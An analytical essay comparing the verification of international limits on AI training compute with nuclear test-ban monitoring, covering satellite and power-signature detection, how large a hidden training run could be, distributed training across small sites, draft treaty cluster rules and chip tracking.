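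A 45-megawatt data centre gives off as much heat as midday sunlight delivers to about 4.5 hectares of ground, so it should stand out, especially at night. Estimating its power use from its roof temperature would be harder. Cooling towers remove much of the heat by evaporating water, so two sites with the same power use could look quite different.

Heat can't identify a training run, because other computing produces heat too. SatVu's picture of a working data centre, for example, shows a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. The Federation of American Scientists lists thermal imaging as a subject for future research, and notes that SatVu launched its second satellite on 30 March 2026, more than two months after the sales article.

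### Records, purchases and people

The local power company has much better data than any satellite, because it measures how much electricity the site takes from the grid. Outsiders usually see this data only if the company, a regulator or the grid operator publishes it. A site with its own turbines may take little from the grid, and Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) reports that the largest proposed AI campuses would generate their own power.

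In the United States, local governments often put building and environmental permits online. Backup diesel generators pollute the air, so a data centre normally needs an air-quality permit, which lists the number and power of its generators and may include blueprints. But permits describe plans, which can change, and the largest AI data centres increasingly have much less backup power than they use. Many other countries publish less, so an analyst studying a Chinese site has to depend more on images, though Chinese substations are often indoors.

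Spending can also reveal a large data centre. Epoch AI puts the cost of a data centre at about 38 million dollars per megawatt of computer power, including 26 million for servers and networks. At that rate, a new site with 27 megawatts of computers would cost about a billion dollars. Builders, equipment makers, lenders and tax officials would know something about a project that size. A verifier could also track the chips from the factories that make them.

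Parked cars show only that people are at work. Staff could reveal much more, since an engineer may know exactly what the computers are training. An informant is the only source available to outside observers who could describe the run directly, but a government can't rely on having one.

### Finding a data centre and knowing what it does

Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a plausible range of 30 to 79%. The database focuses on large sites that opened in 2024 or later and is not meant to list every site. Still, its coverage differs in kind from that of a seismic network, which can detect a large explosion in a place nobody was watching.

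The search for data centres usually starts with a news story, a company announcement or a permit. After the New York Times reported on Amazon data centres in Mississippi, for example, Epoch AI searched images of Madison County for freshly cleared land. It found large buildings there and recognised the design from an Amazon site in Indiana. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that analysts could reliably find data centres in images without such a lead. Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of AI chips with no obvious cooling fans outside, and smaller data centres may occupy ordinary offices or industrial buildings.

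There are also many possible sites. Uptime Intelligence has counted more than 350 data-centre campuses announced since early 2021 that would each use over 100 megawatts. Some may never open, but any one of them could power two training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP at once, even on H100s.

Learning what a site's computers are doing is harder than finding the site. Epoch AI counts a site as an AI data centre if it has hardware specialised for AI, whether the owner uses it for experiments, training or serving customers. Outsiders may even have to guess who the user is. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* names Google DeepMind as the user but marks the entry "speculative". At Colossus 1, the user changed completely in May 2026, when Anthropic agreed to use all of the site's computing capacity. Outsiders know this from the agreement, since the chips and cooling equipment could have stayed the same.

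Running trained models for customers, known as inference, may also account for most of the computing in AI data centres. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (2025) cites older estimates that inference used 35 to 60% of the energy for AI models, and a projection that it will make up 85% of AI computing load by 2028. If the projection is right, a verifier who picked a busy AI data centre at random would usually find it running models rather than training them.

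The problem gets worse as sites grow. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. In September 2024 the record holder was Colossus 1, with 100,000 H100s, and a 90-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP would have used about a third of its capacity. The same run would use 3% of the capacity of Colossus 2. If the run used the whole site at 40% utilisation, it would finish in less than three days.

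### Can power patterns reveal training?

Training makes a data centre's power use rise and fall in a distinctive rhythm. In each step, thousands of chips calculate at the same time, then exchange their results before starting the next step. They use less power during the exchange, typically by about 30%, and the cycle repeats roughly once a second. For a 45-megawatt run, the swing would be around 10 megawatts. Scher and Thiergart cite Meta's training of its Llama 3.1 model, which caused sudden changes of tens of megawatts across a data centre. When a data centre serves customers, their requests arrive at different times, so its power use should vary less regularly.

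The best evidence that training can be distinguished from other work comes from readings taken inside the chip. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) recorded power, temperature, memory use and six other readings once a second. They tested nine kinds of Nvidia chip in 1,404 runs of training, inference, scientific computing, cryptocurrency mining and graphics. Their software distinguished training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy. Accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% for the hardest types of disguised work when the software had not seen that disguise before. The readings also pass through the operator's computers, so an inspector would need protection against false data.

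In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) avoided that problem by clamping a probe around the power cable of a single Nvidia H200. From five-second recordings, they could separate training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were new to their software. The non-AI work was mostly basic operations such as sorting and matrix multiplication. It did not include complete scientific programs or cryptocurrency mining, so the result is weaker evidence about how well the method identifies those.

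An inspector might not need examples of forbidden work to detect it. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, first recorded an H200 while it was idle or serving a small model, then looked for anything different. The method detected all 188 periods of hidden training on the test day, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 32,000 separately monitored chips would raise about 87,000 false alarms a day, so the inspector would have to combine the readings or check only a sample. The first recording must also be free of hidden training, which can stop the software from detecting later training without any warning.

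These experiments all need equipment at the chip. A meter on the main supply of a data centre would be less intrusive, and *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) studies one using simulated data. Its software divides a five-minute recording into overlapping 16-second pieces and measures how strongly the power varies at each frequency. It then searches for a rhythm of about one cycle a second that continues from piece to piece. The software allows for gradual changes in the rhythm, because a hot or faulty chip can slow the whole run.

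When the simulated operator did not try to hide, this method detected at least 96% of training runs, with false alarms in 1% of recordings. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. Averaging over a full second mostly cancels out the high and low phases, and the detection rate falls to about a third. An ordinary electricity meter that records use every 15 minutes would therefore be too slow.

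The study's weak point is its model of inference. The training model follows published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues designed the inference model themselves and have not checked it against a real data centre. They gave inference no steady rhythm, which is the difference from training that their software looks for. They acknowledge that real inference can have a steady rhythm, for instance when a company processes a large batch of documents overnight.

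Scientific computing could also be mistaken for AI training, since many simulations alternate between calculating and exchanging results, as training does. Bitcoin mining should be easier to rule out, because the machines work independently and nothing makes them slow down together. Kimpson and colleagues did not test either workload. Equipment that smooths a data centre's power demand to protect the grid could also remove the rhythm in that demand before it reached the meter.

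All these methods need access to the chips or to the site's power supply. A satellite is a poor substitute because it takes only occasional pictures and the cooling system evens out changes in heat that last less than a second. The 2 Hz meter therefore needs the host's permission, as did the instruments that American scientists lowered into a hole at Semipalatinsk in 1988, whereas a distant seismometer does not.

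A perfect detector of training would not be enough to enforce a compute threshold, because a permitted run can have the same rhythm as a forbidden one. The verifier would also have to measure the run's size, and total energy use is a poor guide to that. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports that, in the worst case, an energy reading alone could not rule out hidden computation as large as the machine's entire declared capacity.

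## How large a training run could be hidden?

A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP might escape distant sensors if its developer spread it over a year. At that pace, the run needs about 8,000 H100s and 11 megawatts, close to the size at which published methods for finding data centres start to fail. A developer could also divide the run among several smaller sites, and each year better training methods reduce the computation needed for a given result.

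### Chips, power and time

With the same assumptions as before (H100s at 40% utilisation, each drawing 1.4 kilowatts with its share of the cooling), runs of different sizes need the following:

| Size of run | Length | H100s | Power | US homes with the same demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 360 days | 80 | 0.11 MW | 100 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 90 days | 320 | 0.45 MW | 410 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 360 days | 800 | 1.1 MW | 1,000 |
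| 10²⁵ FLOP | 90 days | 3,200 | 4.5 MW | 4,100 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 360 days | 8,000 | 11 MW | 10,000 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 90 days | 32,000 | 45 MW | 41,000 |

The last column follows Scher and Thiergart, who compare 6 megawatts to the demand of about 5,500 homes.

Many ordinary businesses use this much power. An electric furnace needs roughly 450 kilowatt-hours to melt a ton of scrap steel, so a steelworks that melts 220,000 tons a year averages 11 megawatts, and one that melts 880,000 tons averages 45. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a US government count of 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, an average of 75 megawatts each, which is more than any run in the table needs. A medium-sized commercial customer typically draws 0.1 megawatts, and the United States has millions of them.

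Most businesses use much less power at night, but cryptocurrency mines, cold stores, telephone exchanges and some factories run around the clock, as data centres do.

A slower run needs fewer chips, but the developer has to keep the secret for longer. Suppose there is a 5% chance each month that an employee talks or an outsider notices something. The chance of discovery is 14% over three months and 46% over a year. The 5% figure is invented, and a smaller site would probably have a lower monthly risk, but a cheating state couldn't assume that the slowest run was the safest.

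### How small a data centre can outsiders find?

Koopmanschap and Barten think outsiders could find most data centres with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody was deliberately hiding them, and that detection becomes much harder below that size. At their estimate of about 1 kilowatt per H100, the threshold is about 10 megawatts. Wasil and colleagues gave no such threshold in their 2024 review of verification methods.

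| H100-equivalents | Largest run in 360 days | What the site looks like from outside |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |
| 1,000 | 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | A building with chillers like those of a hospital, hotel or supermarket |
| 10,000 | 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | A fairly small building with cooling towers or very large chillers |

Their argument is based on cooling equipment. Ten thousand H100s fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above roughly 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3% of smaller ones do, so a row of large towers beside a small building is unusual. But the country has nearly 6 million commercial buildings, almost all of them below that size, so well over 100,000 small buildings have a cooling tower. An analyst would therefore also have to judge the size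 and type of the towers.

The best test of this so far used a program by Joshua Clymer that looks for data centres in satellite images. It detected every data centre above 10 megawatts in the sample but missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. Four sites are very few to base a threshold on. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure of 10,000 depends on this single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

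They are much less confident about a state actively hiding its chips. They say nobody could then rule out a secret site with between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents, although one at the upper end would be difficult to conceal. In a year, 100,000 H100s could complete a run of 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

The number of untraced chips sets a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden training run. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million advanced AI chips produced worldwide to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace most of the rest, leaving about a million. Those chips probably belong to many owners, so a single hidden cluster would have to be much smaller.

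The US Department of Justice has accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China through another company, as Epoch AI notes in its work on smuggling. At about $30,000 a chip, that would be some 80,000 H100s, enough to finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in five weeks.

The AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed scenarios about AI, has estimated how many chips China could secretly set aside before an agreement with the United States began. According to a passage quoted in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, the group estimated with 80% confidence that a competent effort started a year in advance could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing capacity without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. Its median estimate at the time was 1.5 million H100-equivalents, not counting the chance that the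 chips would be found later.

That would be more computing capacity than Colossus 2 has now. A state would have to obtain the chips and also power and cool them, and at today's efficiency they would need more than a gigawatt. To hide them, the state would have to spread them over many sites or wait for chips that used much less energy.

The same plan assumes that about 99% of AI computing capacity is in large data centres that their owners could declare, according to a summary in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Even if that is right, the remaining 1% of 20.2 million chips is about 200,000, which could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in two weeks if they were all H100s working together. Epoch AI says of its own search, in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, that data centres below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant share of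 AI computing capacity.

### Keeping a hidden site running

Large runs need frequent repairs. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected faults interrupted it 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a run on 100,000 H100s would stop about every half hour. Some repairs are manual, such as cleaning an optical connection or unplugging a part and plugging it back in.

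In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) doubt that a state would hide a large run under the sea, mainly because technicians couldn't easily reach the equipment. They examined a run on 100,000 H100s, which they expect to draw 150 to 200 megawatts, and found that power and cooling would be manageable. A very well-funded state might make up for the limited access with a great deal of spare hardware, but this would take a lot of money and time. They conclude that hidden sites on land, whether underground or in industrial buildings, are a more likely danger.

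A site on land can have a repair crew, but each technician is another person who could reveal the run. Longer runs need more repairs and more orders for spare parts.

### Dividing a run among several sites

A state could avoid building one large site by training a single model at several smaller ones. In the simplest arrangement, each site has a complete copy of the model and trains it on different text. After every step, the sites average their adjustments to the parameters so that the copies don't become separate models.

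Averaging requires a lot of data. A model with 100 billion parameters, at 2 bytes each, produces 200 gigabytes of adjustments per step. Over a connection of 25 gigabits per second, sending them takes

200 × 8 / 25 = 64 seconds

If the computation for each step takes 10 seconds, the chips would work only 14% of the time. Inside a data centre, much faster connections largely remove this delay.

DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind, lets each site train alone for many steps before the sites combine their changes. With 500 steps between exchanges, the chips in the example would run for 5,000 seconds and then sit idle for 64, so they would be busy 99% of the time. Over a 1-gigabit-per-second connection, each exchange would take 27 minutes, but the chips would still be busy three-quarters of the time.

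Import AI (2025), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, describes an improved version called Streaming DiLoCo. The sites exchange a different part of the model each time, which reduces peak traffic, and the chips keep training during the exchange. With a fast enough connection, the chips hardly have to wait.

Training across separate sites can waste computation even when the chips stay busy. The longer the sites train independently, the more their copies of the model differ, and averaging the copies may give a worse model than the same chips would have trained in one place. The developer then needs extra computation to reach the same quality. Scher and Thiergart use 30% extra computation as an example and think a determined government would accept it, but the figure is an assumption that nobody has measured on a frontier model.

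Developers have already trained frontier models across more than one site. Google used several data centres for Gemini Ultra, and one outside estimate, cited by Scher and Thiergart, is that the run used roughly 49,000 to 78,000 chips. Google's private network was fast enough to keep the sites synchronised throughout, so the run didn't need DiLoCo. The run is good evidence that a state with fast links between a few large sites could do the same.

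Public runs over slower connections have been much smaller. Prime Intellect, a start-up, used an open version of DiLoCo to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on about a trillion tokens. By the usual rule, that is

6 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹² = 6 × 10²² FLOP

or about one 1,700th of a 10²⁶-FLOP run. INTELLECT-1 showed that the method works over the internet, but a model ten or fifty times as large has to exchange far more data, and more sites mean more copies to keep together. A frontier run over ordinary connections therefore looks possible but unproven.

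Even an imperfect method could greatly reduce the size of each site. Take the year-long run of 10²⁶ FLOP and suppose that dividing it among 20 sites costs an extra 30%. Each site would then need

8,000 × 1.3 / 20 = 520 chips

and about 0.7 megawatts. For a 90-day run, each would need about 2,100 chips and 2.9 megawatts. Both are well below the size at which Koopmanschap and Barten expect detection to become unreliable. Scher and Thiergart's own example is larger, with 5,000 H100s at each of 20 sites. They think a state that had the chips could probably hide every one of those sites.

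More sites also give investigators more chances to find one. If they have an independent 1% chance of finding each of 20 sites, they have an 18% chance of finding at least one. With a 5% chance per site this rises to 64%, and with 10% to 88%. The sites would probably share suppliers, software and some staff, so finding one might lead investigators to the others. But investigators would have to recognise what they had found, and 520 chips in an office building could belong to many kinds of legal business. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) therefore recommends combining satellite images and public records with inspections of suspect sites, while acknowledging that decentralised training makes all of these less effective.

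### A treaty that counts clusters of 16 chips

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants governments to halt the development of superhuman AI, has drafted a treaty that tries to deal with small sites directly. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the treaty would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor those above 10²². Other draft agreements set absolute limits at 10²⁵ or 10²⁷.

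A lower limit is much harder to verify. A cheating state would need about 80,000 H100s and 113 megawatts to exceed 10²⁷ FLOP in a year, but only 80 H100s and about as much power as 100 homes use to exceed 10²⁴. No satellite could reliably find a site that small, so MIRI's draft relies on registering chips.

The draft would require owners to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. At 40% utilisation, 16 H100s would take five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP and about 500 years to reach 10²⁶, so a single cluster within the limit is fairly harmless. But someone could link many of them, so the draft treats chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, have connections faster than 25 gigabits per second between machines, or work together over any network. A secret network of small clusters would still break the rules, but its owner could claim that each one was independent.

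MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes how a researcher there simulated such networks, extrapolating from published experiments to scales nobody had tried. MIRI then added a second limit of 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory per unregistered cluster. That is the memory of 16 H100s, so the limit changes nothing for that chip, but it is stricter than the original rule for chips with more memory relative to their speed. The older Nvidia A100 has the same 80 gigabytes as an H100 but is about a third as fast, so the original rule allowed about 50 of them in an unregistered cluster and the new one allows 16.

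Memory also limits the size of the model. Training commonly takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, because the chips store the adjustments and some running averages as well as the parameters. A cluster with 1,280 gigabytes can therefore train a model of up to about 80 billion parameters on its own. For a larger model, the developer would have to split each copy among several clusters, which would need to exchange data in the middle of every training step.

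MIRI calculates that the memory limit nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and requires five times as many clusters. The violator would need tens of thousands of clusters, with technicians visiting each one. MIRI considers it highly unlikely that this could stay secret, given the treaty's chip tracking, inspections and rewards for informants.

MIRI's argument is plausible for a frontier-scale run, but it is much weaker for a run just over the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. Eighty H100s, split into five clusters of 16, would reach that limit in a year if the clusters worked together without any loss. Each cluster would draw about 22 kilowatts, and a handful of trusted people could look after all five.

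### How better methods shrink the target

Scher and Thiergart use an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that better methods cut the computation needed to train an equally good model by a factor of about three each year. The estimate is very uncertain, ranging from a halving every 14 months to one every 5 months, or a yearly factor of 1.8 to 5.3.

After t years of improvement by a factor of g per year, a run that once took C FLOP takes only

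C / gᵗ

For a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, three years of progress would have these effects:

| Yearly improvement | FLOP needed after three years | H100s for a 360-day run | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 1,400 | 1.9 MW |
| 3 times | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 300 | 0.42 MW |
| 5.3 times | 6.7 × 10²³ | 54 | 0.08 MW |

Even with the slowest improvement, the run falls from near the limit of what satellites can find to well below it. Chips are also becoming more energy-efficient. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a chip's computation per unit of energy grows 1.6-fold a year, or about fourfold in three years. In the middle row, newer chips would reduce the power to about 0.1 megawatts.

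DeepSeek-V3 shows how small a capable model's training run could already be in December 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained it on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. At 1.4 kilowatts each, they would have drawn about 3 megawatts. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The run therefore took about

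6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) = 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 performed about as well as the leading models of the time. A law limiting training runs to 10²⁵ FLOP would have allowed V3's, and Clymer's program missed data centres of about the same power as the one that trained V3.

The figure of 2,048 chips covers only the final run. DeepSeek said that its published training cost excluded earlier research and experiments. A secret project would also need to do that work unless it could copy methods others had already tested, so its total computation could be several times that of the run it was trying to hide.

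Rapid progress also discourages very long runs. Suppose a state has a fixed number of chips, has to finish in D years and can't change its method once it has started. If it waits s years before starting, the value of the computation it can do is proportional to

gˢ × (D − s)

The best length for the run, D − s, is 1 / ln(g) years, which is about 11 months if methods improve threefold a year and about 20 months if they improve 1.8-fold. Beyond that length, waiting for better methods would be more productive than running the same chips for longer, so a state can't make a run as small as it likes just by taking more time.

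### Would a hidden run fall behind?

More efficient methods also help legal developers. If they use the same methods and many more chips, their models should stay ahead of a model trained in secret. Scher and Thiergart accept that watching the developers with the most computing power may be enough if an agreement is meant to control only the most capable systems.

Suppose the largest legal run uses 10²⁷ FLOP and a hidden run uses 10²⁶. Better methods make both more productive, so the legal run keeps its tenfold lead. The capacity of the largest data centres has been doubling every seven months. If legal runs grew at that rate, they would be about 35 times larger in three years, and about 350 times larger than the run of a hidden project that still had the same chips.

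But an agreement that limits training would stop or slow that growth. If governments wanted to hold capabilities steady while training methods improved threefold a year, they would have to lower the legal limit from 10²⁷ FLOP to 3.7 × 10²⁵ over three years. The hidden run of 10²⁶ FLOP would then be almost three times as large as any legal one. Lowering the limit would therefore increase the advantage a state could gain by secretly exceeding it while others complied.

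The AI Futures Project tries to avoid this problem by letting legal computing capacity grow and restricting progress in training methods instead. In its scenario, a covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents while the world has around 200 million, so it advances slowly. The plan depends partly on keeping new methods from the covert project, because research results spread much more easily than chips. If the covert researchers found better methods on their own, the rules would prevent legal developers from doing the same.

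A hidden run that produces a worse model than the legal ones could still be dangerous if the agreement is meant to prevent a particular ability, such as giving useful help with a biological weapon. The verifier would have to find every run capable of producing that ability, and the computation required would keep falling whether or not the leading models improved.

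## Where does the comparison hold, and where does it fail?

A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP uses about as much energy as an 84-kiloton nuclear explosion releases, but its developer can spread that energy over many months and many buildings. That spread is the biggest difference for remote monitoring. The comparison works better for large data centres, which stand for years and need chips from a few companies.

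### The same energy at a different speed

At 45 megawatts for 90 days, the run uses

(4.5 × 10⁷ watts) × (7.8 × 10⁶ seconds) ≈ 3.5 × 10¹⁴ joules

which is 84 kilotons, or more than five Hiroshima bombs. A bomb would release this energy in about a microsecond, so its average power would be nearly eight trillion times the data centre's.

A nuclear weapon test has to release its energy almost instantly. If about 5 kilograms of plutonium released the energy of an 84-kiloton explosion over 90 days, the device would be a 45-megawatt reactor, and running it would not show whether a bomb design worked. Splitting the test into 84 explosions of 1 kiloton wouldn't help either, because each would be easy to detect and none would show whether the 84-kiloton design worked.

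Training consists of a great many small steps, each of which starts from the parameters that the last one produced. A developer can save the parameters, switch off the machines, carry on elsewhere a month later and end up with the same model. The power that outsiders could notice at each site is

power per site = total energy / (time × number of sites)

and the developer chooses both the time and the number of sites. Going from 90 days at one site to a year at 20 sites cuts the power per site from 45 to about 0.7 megawatts, even if the split costs 30% more computation. That is a reduction by a factor of about 60, not far below the 72 that a salt cavity achieved for a nuclear test in 1966. A larger cavity would hardly have improved on 72, but a developer with good enough network links could keep adding sites.

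The best argument that slowing a training run would not hide it is that the run would still need about 97 million kilowatt-hours. But the United States uses roughly 4 trillion kilowatt-hours a year, about 40,000 times as much, so the run would not stand out in national figures.

Energy is also a poorer measure of a training run than of an explosion. Yield is energy by definition, but the energy used per FLOP depends on the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. Kimpson and colleagues measured this energy use on Nvidia A100 chips. An operator could do the declared work with less energy than expected and use the energy saved for hidden work. One schedule designed to match the expected energy use hid work equal to at least 41% of what the machine could have computed in the declared format. With the strictest extra conditions, including the right to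 rerun the declared work, the verifier could reduce the possible hidden share to about 6%, but that requires the operator's cooperation.

### Likenesses and differences

| | Underground nuclear test | Large training run |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | About a microsecond | Days to a year or more |
| Legal activities that resemble it | Mine blasts, which are usually distinguishable | Most other work in AI data centres |
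| Proof from a distance | Fresh xenon, if it escapes | None known |
| Size that matters | Much the same for decades | Falls every year |
| Product | Knowledge about a weapon | A finished model |
| Physical traces | Cavity, radioactive debris | None that identify the run |
| Visible preparations | Tunnels, also used for legal experiments | Buildings and cooling, also used for legal computing |
| Scarce ingredient | Plutonium or enriched uranium | Advanced chips |

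Earthquakes and mine blasts make nuclear explosions harder to identify, but the CTBT bans these explosions for every purpose, so proving that one took place also proves a violation. Finding a data centre proves very little, because data centres have innocent uses. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. AI sites have multiplied since then, so the current numbers are probably higher.

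*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) compares large computing clusters with missile silos and fermenters. Missile silos are large, fixed and hard to mistake for anything else, so satellites could count them. A fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, which is partly why the treaty against biological weapons still has no standing inspection system. Daley places computing clusters somewhere between the two because they are easy to recognise as industrial sites, but the same chips may serve customers, researchers and intelligence agencies.

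Inspectors can sometimes tell similar things apart at close range. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* notes that inspectors under the 1987 missile treaty distinguished types of missile by measuring neutrons. The nearest equivalent for AI training is the rhythm it produces in the power supply. Kimpson and colleagues simulated eight ways of hiding that rhythm from a meter at the site, and only extreme variation in the amount of work per step hid it to any great extent. The strongest form of this method hid training in up to 73% of five-minute recordings, but a full day of recordings still exposed 87% of the runs.

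In tests on a very small model, hiding the rhythm with irregular steps also increased the computation needed to reach the same result by 93 to 267%. A large battery between the chips and the meter might hide the rhythm without slowing the training, though the study did not test one. These results make the rhythm a promising counterpart to the seismologists' ratio of P to S waves, at least for a verifier with access to the site.

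### Proof, and what remains afterwards

Test-ban monitors can confirm that an explosion was nuclear by detecting freshly produced radioactive xenon. They couldn't use a data centre's heat to identify the computation behind it, because training a model and storing photographs produce the same kind of heat.

A nuclear test also leaves evidence at the site, even when it is far too small for distant sensors to detect. According to *Machine learning inference of fission yields from gamma spectroscopy* (2026), inspectors could measure gamma rays from the debris inside a test vessel and from atoms in its walls that neutrons had made radioactive. These measurements can indicate the yield and how close the material came to a self-sustaining chain reaction. A training run doesn't make the chips radioactive, and the evidence it leaves consists of files, which the operator can delete.

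The operator can also copy the trained model, which is the most important file. A model with 500 billion parameters, at 2 bytes each, takes up a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. A 25-gigabit-per-second connection can send it abroad in just over five minutes. Closing the data centre after that would not remove the copy. Daley says that a system that catches a run only after somebody has copied the model "provides information, not a warning".

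Monitors may have weeks to notice a training run and object, whereas a nuclear test is over before the first seismometer records it. If inspectors could start work nine days after a request, as under the CTBT, they could arrive early in a 90-day run. But a run of 10²⁶ FLOP that used all of Colossus 2 would finish in under three days. A state that owns a very large legal site could therefore complete a forbidden run there before inspectors arrived, and would not need a secret site.

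A trained model is also ready to use almost immediately, while a tested weapon still takes years to build and deploy. The model's owner needs chips to run it for many users, which monitors can also look for, but a single dangerous task may need far fewer chips.

Monitoring nuclear tests has become easier over time. Since 1958, the detection threshold for ordinary underground explosions has fallen more than 150-fold, while the yields needed to develop a thermonuclear weapon have hardly changed. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given AI model threefold each year, the size of training run that monitors need to detect would fall 150-fold in about four and a half years, and satellites would have to improve at the same rate to keep up.

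### Where AI is easier

Monitors of large data centres also have the advantage of being able to look again. For the alleged Chinese test of June 2020, outsiders have a few seconds of recordings, and no new instrument can add to them. If a satellite picture of a data centre is unclear, analysts can order another the next week, wait for a cold night to measure its heat, or look for the permit. They can also watch its construction for a year or more. Daley calls a large run a "reasonably visible industrial event" that can produce evidence before the model is finished.

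Such a run also takes a larger amount of scarce equipment than a bomb does. The year-long version needs about 8,000 H100s, which would cost about $240 million at $30,000 each. Manufacturing, selling, shipping and installing them can all leave records. Wasil and colleagues suggest comparing a region's chip imports with the needs of its declared data centres. A large surplus would be a reason to ask questions even if no satellite had found a suspicious building.

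### Following the chips

Scher and Thiergart therefore argue that verifiers should concentrate on chips. Small sites are hard to find, and AI chips are not physically distinctive. Power would not be a serious obstacle for a government, since each American naval reactor produces tens to low hundreds of megawatts.

A rule about data centres would also cover too much. In 2024, more than 80% of data-centre electricity went to work other than AI. If a treaty made states declare every site above 5 megawatts, they would have to reveal classified government computers that might contain no AI chips. Inspectors would still have to look for the chips.

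The strongest part of the case is how few companies make the chips. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 relevant factories. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all the most advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory those processors need, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, builds the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at these factories could record every chip as it left. Recording chips would work equally well no matter how low the compute threshold was set, whereas a satellite search would fail once the forbidden runs were small enough.

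The nuclear model for this approach is the International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) audit of uranium and plutonium. *If you can't trust then verify*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, describes the reasoning that most of the danger depends on one scarce resource and can be controlled by controlling that resource. The comparison is reasonable, but uranium and plutonium are radioactive, which helps border guards find them, while a smuggled AI chip looks much like other electronics.

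Audits can also miss what a government does not declare. Before 1991, IAEA inspectors in Iraq checked declared nuclear material while a secret weapons programme went on elsewhere. *From Particles to Policy* (2026), which looks for precedents for monitoring the use of reflective particles to cool the planet, attributes such failures to a lack of independent monitoring. It praises the test-ban network for using its own measurements as the main evidence, regardless of what the suspected state reports. A chip register would be much less independent.

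Such a register would also start late, because perhaps a million AI chips already have no known owner. If no more went missing, those chips would make up a shrinking share of the world's supply, but better training methods would let their owners do more with them each year. A treaty would have to define an AI chip. Scher and Thiergart worry that somebody might eventually train a large model on many gaming processors, which governments could hardly track without intruding on millions of homes.

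Secret chip factories seem a more distant danger. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could build one for the most advanced chips today. Factories for simpler chips would become more useful to cheats as the computation needed to train a dangerous model fell, but they would still be larger and easier to find than the data centres they supplied.

Knowing who bought a chip doesn't show where it is now. Scher and Thiergart describe checking its location by timing its replies to servers in known places. A signal travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. But each chip proves its identity with a secret key, and someone who extracted that key could have another device answer in the chip's place.

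Even an accurate location doesn't show what a chip is computing. To find that out, inspectors would need logs, meters or special hardware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that most of the mechanisms a treaty would need for this still require research, and that those available today mainly suit domestic regulation.

Despite these problems, Scher and Thiergart have the better argument when the threshold is near or below 10²⁶ FLOP, because the alternative is searching for sites that nobody knows how to recognise. They would still watch data-centre construction. A large undeclared site would be one of the few independent signs that the chip register was wrong.

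### A remote sign as a reason to visit

The comparison with test-ban monitoring holds best in the use of distant signals to justify a closer look. Wasil and colleagues note that the IAEA already uses satellite images to check what states report and to plan inspections. For AI, unexplained cooling towers or a surplus of imported chips could justify a visit even if they didn't prove that a forbidden training run was taking place.

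Inspectors looking for AI chips would have a much easier search than inspectors under the CTBT. Ten thousand H100s fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, while a CTBT search area can be 500,000 times as large. Once inside the building, inspectors could count the chips.

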